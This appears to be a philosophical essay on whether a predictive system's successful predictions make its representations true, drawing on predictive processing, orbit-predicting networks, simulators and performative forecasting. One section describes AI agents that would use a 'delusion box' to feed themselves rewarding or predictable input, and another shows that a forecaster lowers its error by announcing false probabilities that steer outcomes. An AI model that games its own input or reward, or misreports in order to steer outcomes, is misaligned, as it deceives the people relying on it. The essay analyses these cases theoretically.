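Hohwy calls such a brain *self-evidencing*, adapting a term from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Suppose someone sees a footprint in the snow and infers that somebody walked past. The walker explains the footprint, and the footprint is her evidence for the walker. This reasoning is circular, but he considers it acceptable and common. In the same way, a brain's model explains its sensory input, and the input becomes evidence for the model. His 2026 book, *The Self-Evidencing Agent*, extends the idea to an agent's existence.

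This is a theory of evidence, which Hohwy keeps separate from truth. He says that, malfunction and sceptical possibilities aside, reducing prediction error will lead the brain towards the true state of affairs. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) examines one such possibility, in which a demon produces all of a person's sensory input, exactly as ordinary people, houses and trees would. Hohwy accepts that her states would be misrepresentations, although her predictions would succeed as often as anyone's. The problem would remain even if she could act, though the demon would be constrained to produce the right input for whatever she did. On Li and Zhang's definition, by contrast, it seems that her experiences would be accurate.

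Anderson, in *Of Bayes and Bullets*, thinks Hohwy has isolated the mind from the world. He objects to an image from Hohwy's 2013 book, in which someone alone in a dark, sealed house tries to work out what is tapping outside. The image suggests that a person has direct access only to events in her nerves. But a person isn't inside her skull, Anderson says, and she has access to air, food and the ground. If access ended at the last cause before the brain, it would not end at the retina, because some synapse or chemical is always closer. The same applies to Li and Zhang's closed room. Their lights are one stage in a chain of causes, and anyone who treats that stage as the limit of what the machine can be right about needs to defend the choice.

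Anderson also denies that Bayesian processing must involve beliefs about a hidden world. Automated artillery systems use Bayes' theorem to aim, but they don't believe anything. He proposes that the brain's calculations configure an organism for successful action rather than build a model for it to consult. His argument against Hohwy's internalism is less persuasive, because he assumes "without argument" that any theory with sceptical consequences contains a mistake. Fabry's *Transcending the evidentiary boundary* also challenges the boundary Hohwy draws between the brain and its surroundings.

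Munro, in *Perceiving as Knowing in the Predictive Mind*, accepts that the brain predicts its input but denies that seeing an apple and hallucinating one are the same mental state. On his view, successfully seeing that there is an apple is a way of knowing that there is one, and nobody can know something false. A hallucination is a failed attempt at such knowledge, even if it happens to be accurate because there is an apple in just that place. Looking closer or touching the apple can reduce the brain's uncertainty by testing whether the input changes as its best hypothesis implies. On this account, the checks that Li and Zhang describe are ways for the perceiver to make contact with the apple, but the truth of what she perceives does not consist in passing them.

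### What the perceiver contributes

Defenders of predictive processing often say that a brain whose predictions succeed is "getting the world right". In *Getting the World Right*, Schlicht and Venter (2019) examine what this requires and describe the goal as a match between predictions and "the actual (causes of the) sensory inputs". The bracketed words matter because a prediction can match the input without being right about its cause. Their own account of perception adopts the ordinary correspondence standard.

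But they argue that content alone doesn't determine what has to be the case for a state to be accurate. Following François Recanati, they add the *mode* of the state, such as perceiving or remembering, and the perceiver. Someone can remember, see and expect that there is a coffee mug in front of her. On this account, the content is the same each time, but the memory concerns an earlier situation and the expectation a later one. For the state to be a perception, the mug must be causing it now. She is also part of the accuracy conditions, because the mug has to be in front of her, but her experience need not represent her in the way it represents the mug.

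This creates a problem for one of Li and Zhang's tests. If a woman sees an apple on a shelf at six o'clock and finds the shelf empty at seven, her expectation was wrong, but her perception at six may have been accurate, because somebody may have eaten the apple since. Checking later is good evidence about the earlier perception only if nothing relevant has changed, and whether anything has changed is another fact about the world.

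The perceiver's position determines which place and time are relevant, but not whether there is an apple there. Her role therefore doesn't support defining truth in terms of her own experience. Schlicht and Venter also point out that accuracy doesn't depend on conscious experience. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they do far better than chance when researchers make them guess what is there. To say that their visual processing usually gets things right, we have to apply accuracy conditions to unconscious states. A lack of conscious experience would therefore not by itself prevent us from applying such conditions to machines.

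It is less helpful for Li and Zhang, because defining truth by each subject's own web could give every subject a separate truth. They could appeal to their account of objective description. They say that machines with different internal signals can agree that a rectangle has four right angles because each has attached the word "rectangle" to its own signals for the same external shape. This explains the agreement, but it relies on a shape outside both machines.

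### Truth as what makes action succeed

Another approach keeps the connection between truth and success but uses success to explain content. In 1927 Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after an unpleasant experience. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous, so he suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, and that the belief is true if they are. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 under the name *success semantics*. Roughly, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that actions based on the belief satisfy the agent's desires.

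For a robot that wants apples and reaches for the shelf, the condition that would guarantee success includes an apple being on the shelf. If the robot has mistaken a lamp for an apple, its belief is false even if its power fails before its gripper reaches the lamp, because that condition didn't hold. A lucky success doesn't make a belief true either. Suppose the robot believes that an apple is 60 cm away when it is really 50 cm away, and its arm happens to stop 10 cm short. The robot gets the apple, but its belief is still false, because an apple 60 cm away would not explain the success.

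Prediction and action therefore matter in success semantics because success helps determine which condition a belief is about. The belief is true if that condition holds, so truth is not defined as success. Millikan's theory has a similar structure, but it depends on a history of selection rather than on desires.

The result is less clear for a machine that only predicts. If its only aim is to predict its lights correctly, the lights coming on as predicted would guarantee success. An apple outside could cause this, but so could anything else that affected the lights in the same way. Li and Zhang's machine also seeks good lights and avoids harmful ones, but these desires still concern lights, so it can satisfy them completely without there being any apples.

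## Where successful prediction and truth come apart

The correspondence account and Li and Zhang's coherence account agree about most ordinary perceptions, so we can't use those to tell which is right. Artificial agents make better test cases because someone usually built the world in which the agent learns and can look up what is in it, while the agent has only its predictions.

### Five laws of gravity

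In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This predicted where they would be but didn't explain why. Isaac Newton explained it with a law of force:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict orbits also recovers this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and trained a network to predict which bins each planet would occupy next. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming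 that the planet stays where it was.

The researchers then trained the network further to output forces. When they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions of the rest were poor. In a larger test, they searched for formulas that fitted its force estimates in five samples of simulated solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them like Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

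The further training included two true force values from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. Without those values, the test might have been unfair, because a planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its path. Heavy and light planets orbit a much heavier sun in nearly the same way.

The planets were where the network predicted, so both accounts count its original predictions as accurate. The five formulas describe its outputs after further training. Before that, it may have had no state about force at all, and therefore no false theory of gravity. A defender of coherence can also reject the five formulas, since they don't match the forces the researchers held back. The experiment does show that an excellent record of predicting positions is poor evidence that a network has found the law behind them.

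Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that is random at first, so neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training, the best simple probe recovered only about 86 per cent of the variation in position from these lists. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. What a network learned then depended on how many past positions it received:

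| Past positions available | Variation in force recovered by probes | Variation in the ellipse's shape recovered by probes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network with 100 positions predicted better, so choosing between the networks on prediction alone would have favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. But neither network is necessarily wrong, because under Newton's law a planet orbiting a single sun does move in an ellipse. The ellipse is less useful in other cases, such as when a rocket fires its engine.

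These results rest on probes, which call for caution. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that even in untrained networks, some formulas computed from the hidden state had correlations of up to 0.908 with a pendulum's energy. The paper's interventions provide better evidence. Its trained networks had an energy-like quantity that their own predictions nearly conserved. Correcting the remaining drift in that quantity improved predictions 50 steps ahead in every network trained on energy-conserving motion, while random corrections usually made them worse.

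A defender of coherence might say that truth comes in degrees, and that Newton's theory is truer than Kepler's because it ties more together. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a similar progression, from Tycho Brahe's tables of positions to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law, but treats the stages as degrees of *understanding*. It allows that someone can understand a system through a partly false model. That seems right, but only if how much a model ties together is different from whether it is true. In Vafa and colleagues' simulation, Newton's law was true of the orbits before any network had been fitted to them, because the researchers had used the law to generate them.

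### Agents that control their own input

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a *delusion box*, a device that lets it replace its sensor readings with any input it chooses. Their agents are versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours simpler ones. An agent that seeks reward would use the box to give itself the input that signals the highest reward. An agent that seeks correct predictions would also use it, because a constant input is perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box, because inputs it chose itself would teach it nothing about the environment.

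Suppose a robot uses the box to show itself a still picture of a bowl full of apples. It always correctly predicts that the same picture will appear the next moment, but the actual bowl is empty. The robot may not be deluded, because if it remembers installing the picture, it can correctly believe that the bowl is empty and still predict the picture. Its states can then count as accurate on both accounts.

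If the robot loses that memory and comes to represent the bowl as full, this state is false on the correspondence account. On the coherence account it seems to be accurate, because it fits the robot's other states and no prediction fails. A defender of the coherence account can reply that only input the system didn't produce should count. But the robot also affects its input whenever it turns its camera, and what it sees then is still evidence. The defender therefore needs to distinguish turning a camera towards a bowl from installing a picture of one, and the obvious difference is that the real bowl affects the input in the first case but not in the second.

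Bill Hibbard proposed giving such agents a *model-based utility function*, which assigns value to the state of the world as the agent's model represents it, instead of to the input. The robot would then want apples in the bowl. Its model would predict that using the box changes only the picture, so the robot would have no reason to use it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out that this requires an accurate model, and that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters, as when someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair. "Accurate" here has to mean more than predicting the input well, because a model of the picture would do that perfectly.

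The *dark-room problem* is that if the brain works only to minimise prediction error, it seems people should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that a creature already has prior expectations. Humans expect light, food and company, so a dark room is surprising for a human.

Someone in a dark room who predicts darkness is right, so the dark-room problem doesn't by itself separate successful prediction from truth. It shows that an agent can have very little error because it has very little to predict. The reply that appeals to prior expectations does separate them. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 at any waking moment. Its surprise at darkness is then 3.0 nats. If the animal learned from its stay in the room and raised the probability to 0.99, its surprise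 would fall to 0.01 nats and it would have no reason to leave. The theory can therefore explain why the animal leaves only if it has some expectations that experience can't revise. A starving animal, for example, must go on expecting to be fed, and that expectation is useful partly because it is false at the time.

Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that this kind of reply makes the theory too easy to save, because its defenders can propose a suitable expectation for anything people do. Giving the animal desires as well as predictions could avoid the problem, but then reducing error would no longer be its only aim.

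### Forecasts that make themselves true

A bank decides that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. Their simplest example is a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast.

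Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 if the forecaster announces 0.5, and rises by a fifth of whatever she adds to that. If she announces 0.70, the chance is 0.74. If she corrects her forecast to 0.74, the chance becomes 0.748. Further corrections take her towards the point where the forecast, *p*, equals the chance it produces:

$$p=0.7+0.2\,(p-0.5)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.75$$

Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast like this *performatively stable*, because retraining on the results would leave it unchanged. It is accurate on both accounts of truth. On the correspondence account, it doesn't matter whether the forecast helped cause the facts. If someone predicts that she will have tea, and then has tea because she predicted it, her prediction is still correct.

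However, 0.75 isn't the forecast with the lowest error. Using the formula Perdomo and colleagues derive for the best forecast, we get:

| Announced chance | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

The forecaster does best by announcing 0.833, which is false. Her exaggeration moves the coin's probability closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Honest probabilities normally minimize expected squared error, but this is guaranteed only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The later survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes *learning*, which reduces error by finding patterns in the data, from *steering*, which reduces it by pushing the world towards what is easy to predict.

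This is a problem for coherence if a prediction counts as holding up when its error is low. A defender could instead require *calibration*, meaning that events given a probability of 75 per cent happen 75 per cent of the time. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts were generally impossible, because people might react in ways that falsified them. But Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if outcomes stay within fixed limits, calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, however they influence events.

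But several incompatible forecasts can each be calibrated. A restaurant might fill up if a popular website predicts that it will be full, stay empty if the site predicts that it will be empty, and fill up half the time if the site gives a 50 per cent chance. Each forecast would be correct if the site published it. Diners couldn't use the 50 per cent forecast to tell which nights will be busy, while either of the others would be right every night. Perdomo shows that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can likewise explain none of the variation in outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that repeated retraining can settle on the forecast with the highest error of this kind.

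None of this makes a calibrated forecast false. The conclusions a forecaster draws from her record are a harder case for coherence. Suppose she always announces 0.75, sees heads 75 per cent of the time, and concludes that the coin would land heads that often whatever she announced. She is wrong, because announcing 0.5 would lower the chance to 0.7. But as long as she keeps announcing 0.75, her results will fit her false belief. A bank could similarly mistake the effects of its own interest rates for the character of its borrowers.

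The defender can reply that she would discover her mistake if she announced different figures at random. This is true, and banks can run such experiments on a small scale. But if she never does, no failed prediction will ever reveal her mistake, just as none revealed the mistake of the woman whose lamp burned before she could check it.

### Trained in a simulator

In 1981 Hilary Putnam imagined brains that have always been in a vat, where a computer supplies all their input. When one of them thinks "there is a tree", the thought has no connection to trees, only to parts of the program. Putnam concluded that the brain's words "tree" and "vat" don't refer to trees and vats. So if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false.

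David Chalmers argues, most fully in his 2022 book *Reality+*, that someone who had always lived in a simulation would be right about most things. The trees she saw would be digital objects, but they would be real and would cause her experiences. Hohwy, by contrast, accepted that a demon's victim would misrepresent her surroundings.

Many robots' control systems learn in a simulator. Suppose one learns to pick up virtual apples, each with a position, a weight of 180 grams and a certain amount of friction. It predicts how an apple will move when the fingers close, and the apple moves that way. On the coherence account, the system's states are accurate. On Chalmers's view, they can also be accurate on the correspondence account, because a data structure causes the system's input and responds to the fingers. One could object that nothing in the computer weighs 180 grams. Chalmers could answer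 that, for this system, weight is whatever makes a thing harder to lift, and the number in the program does that.

The engineers then copy the trained network into a real robot. To hold an apple between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least the apple's weight divided by twice the coefficient of friction. If the simulator always used a coefficient of 0.8, each finger needed to press with only 1.1 newtons. If the real apple is wet and the coefficient is 0.4, each finger needs 2.2 newtons. A robot that learned to press with 1.5 newtons will drop it.

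(Engineers reduce such failures by varying friction, weight and size during training. In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation. The real hand then finished about 60 per cent of moderately scrambled cubes and 20 per cent of the hardest ones.)

Both accounts imply that the robot is wrong about the wet apple, but they differ about its earlier states. If accuracy is fit with the system's *whole* web of experience, the failures in the kitchen count against what the robot represented in the simulator, even though the virtual apples had exactly the friction it expected. A defender of this account could limit the web to one environment at a time. But the robot may have no signal that it has moved from the simulator to the kitchen, so someone else would have to draw the boundary by checking which objects caused its input.

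If the real apples are dry and behave exactly like the virtual ones, none of the robot's predictions fail after the transfer. On Putnam's causal approach, its "apple" state might still refer to virtual apples for a while, much as Evans thought a file stays attached to its main source. The robot would then be wrong about the first real apple it handled, even though it picked it up perfectly. That is hard to believe. The state more plausibly had less specific content all along, something like "a graspable thing of about this size and weight", which is true of the real apple and, if Chalmers is right, of the virtual ones too.

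### Perceptions that track payoff

Donald Hoffman argues that evolution favours perceptions that track what is good for a creature over perceptions that track the truth. In simulations he published with Justin Mark and Brian Marion in 2010, creatures competed for territories that held different amounts of a resource. Some perceived the amount, and others perceived only its benefit to them. When a moderate amount was best, as it is with salt or water, the creatures that perceived only benefit often drove the others to extinction.

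A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a pond holds between 1 and 9 units of water, each amount equally likely. Drinking from a pond with 5 units gives the best payoff, which is 5, and each unit more or less reduces the payoff by 1. Each creature can have only two perceptions. Creature T sees "low" for 1 to 4 units and "high" for 5 to 9. Creature F sees green for 3 to 7 units and red for anything else. Given a low pond and a high one, T does better by choosing the high one, which gives an average payoff of 3.0. F chooses green over red and averages 3.8.

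In 2021 Hoffman and colleagues published a theorem to the same effect. With 100 possible perceptions, the payoff strategy beats the truth strategy for at least 98 per cent of possible payoff functions and prior probabilities. But their truth strategy picks the single most likely state of the world and acts as if it were certain. A creature that kept all the probabilities and weighted the payoffs by them would do as well as one using the payoff strategy.

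Much also depends on having only one need. Suppose the creatures sometimes want to float a raft, which gives a payoff equal to the number of units. Green ponds and red ponds both average 5 units, so F's colours are now useless:

| | Drinking | Floating a raft |
|---|---|---|
| T, choosing "high" | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| F, choosing green, or either colour for the raft | 3.8 | 5.0 |

If both needs are equally common, T does better. Manolo Martínez argued in 2019 that usefulness can push representations towards truth in a family of such cases. In 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues used evolutionary simulations to argue that creatures with changing goals need accurate perception.

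Jonathan Cohen objected in 2015 that we can't say whether a perception is accurate until we have said what it represents. F's green is false of a pond with 3 units if it means "there is a lot of water", but always true if it means "the amount is between 3 and 7" or "this is good to drink". Theories that derive content from function make readings of the second kind more natural, and on those readings, by tracking payoff, F accurately perceives a different property. Critics also complain that Hoffman's argument undermines itself, since biologists learned about evolution by looking at things. Hoffman replies that he relies only on the abstract mathematics of selection.

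The example of F doesn't support the view that accuracy *is* predictive success. F gets a good drink from a green pond because of how much water is in it, and we needed that amount to calculate every payoff in the table. A defender of coherence may still welcome Hoffman's conclusion, because F's perceptions support good predictions without mirroring quantities. Li and Zhang's priority principle also leads a machine to sort its signals by what matters to its survival.

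### Accuracy as success in control

One recent proposal in predictive processing connects accuracy to *adaptive control*, an organism's ability to regulate itself and its surroundings as conditions change. A tick that detects butyric acid, which mammals give off, lets go of its plant and often lands on an animal. If it misses, it uses energy climbing back up, so it benefits from predicting more accurately where the acid is coming from. New Caledonian crows can apply a prediction in an unfamiliar situation, as when one bends a wire into a hook to reach food. On this view, current AI systems are worse at filling in the details of a new situation because what counts as accurate for them depends on a fixed training set rather than on continuous contact with the environment.

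The proposal, however, defines accuracy by trueness and precision rather than by success. *Trueness* is how close the average prediction is to the actual value, and *precision* is how narrowly the predictions are spread. Trueness is a form of correspondence, and organisms need it for control.

An accurate prediction could instead be defined as one that gives a system control. This definition handles some cases better than coherence does. A robot that shows itself a picture of a full battery will soon stop working, and an animal that stays in a dark room will starve. A spacecraft that had learned only to continue ellipses would miss its target when it fired its engine, so control can reveal a limitation that predicting undisturbed orbits doesn't.

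The coin is a counterexample to the stronger view. A forecaster who wants a predictable coin gains more control by announcing 0.833 than by announcing 0.75, but only 0.75 is the coin's actual chance. The view also doesn't cover a network that predicts orbits and controls nothing. And if two creatures drink equally well, the view provides no way to distinguish one that is right about how much water there is from one that is right only about whether to drink it.

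Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, take a similar view of neural networks. They adopt the pragmatist maxim that whatever works is true, and deny that anything inside a network has to mirror reality. But they also give the example of someone who puts her clock forward to avoid being late, and they call her belief false even though it leads to the desired outcome. They must therefore mean something by "false" other than that the belief doesn't work.

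A thermostat raises the same difficulty. Supporters of predictive processing sometimes treat its set temperature as a prediction. On this view, a thermostat set to 21 degrees in a 17-degree room turns the heating on because its prediction doesn't match the room's temperature. If it accurately predicted 17, the heating would stay off and the room would stay cold.
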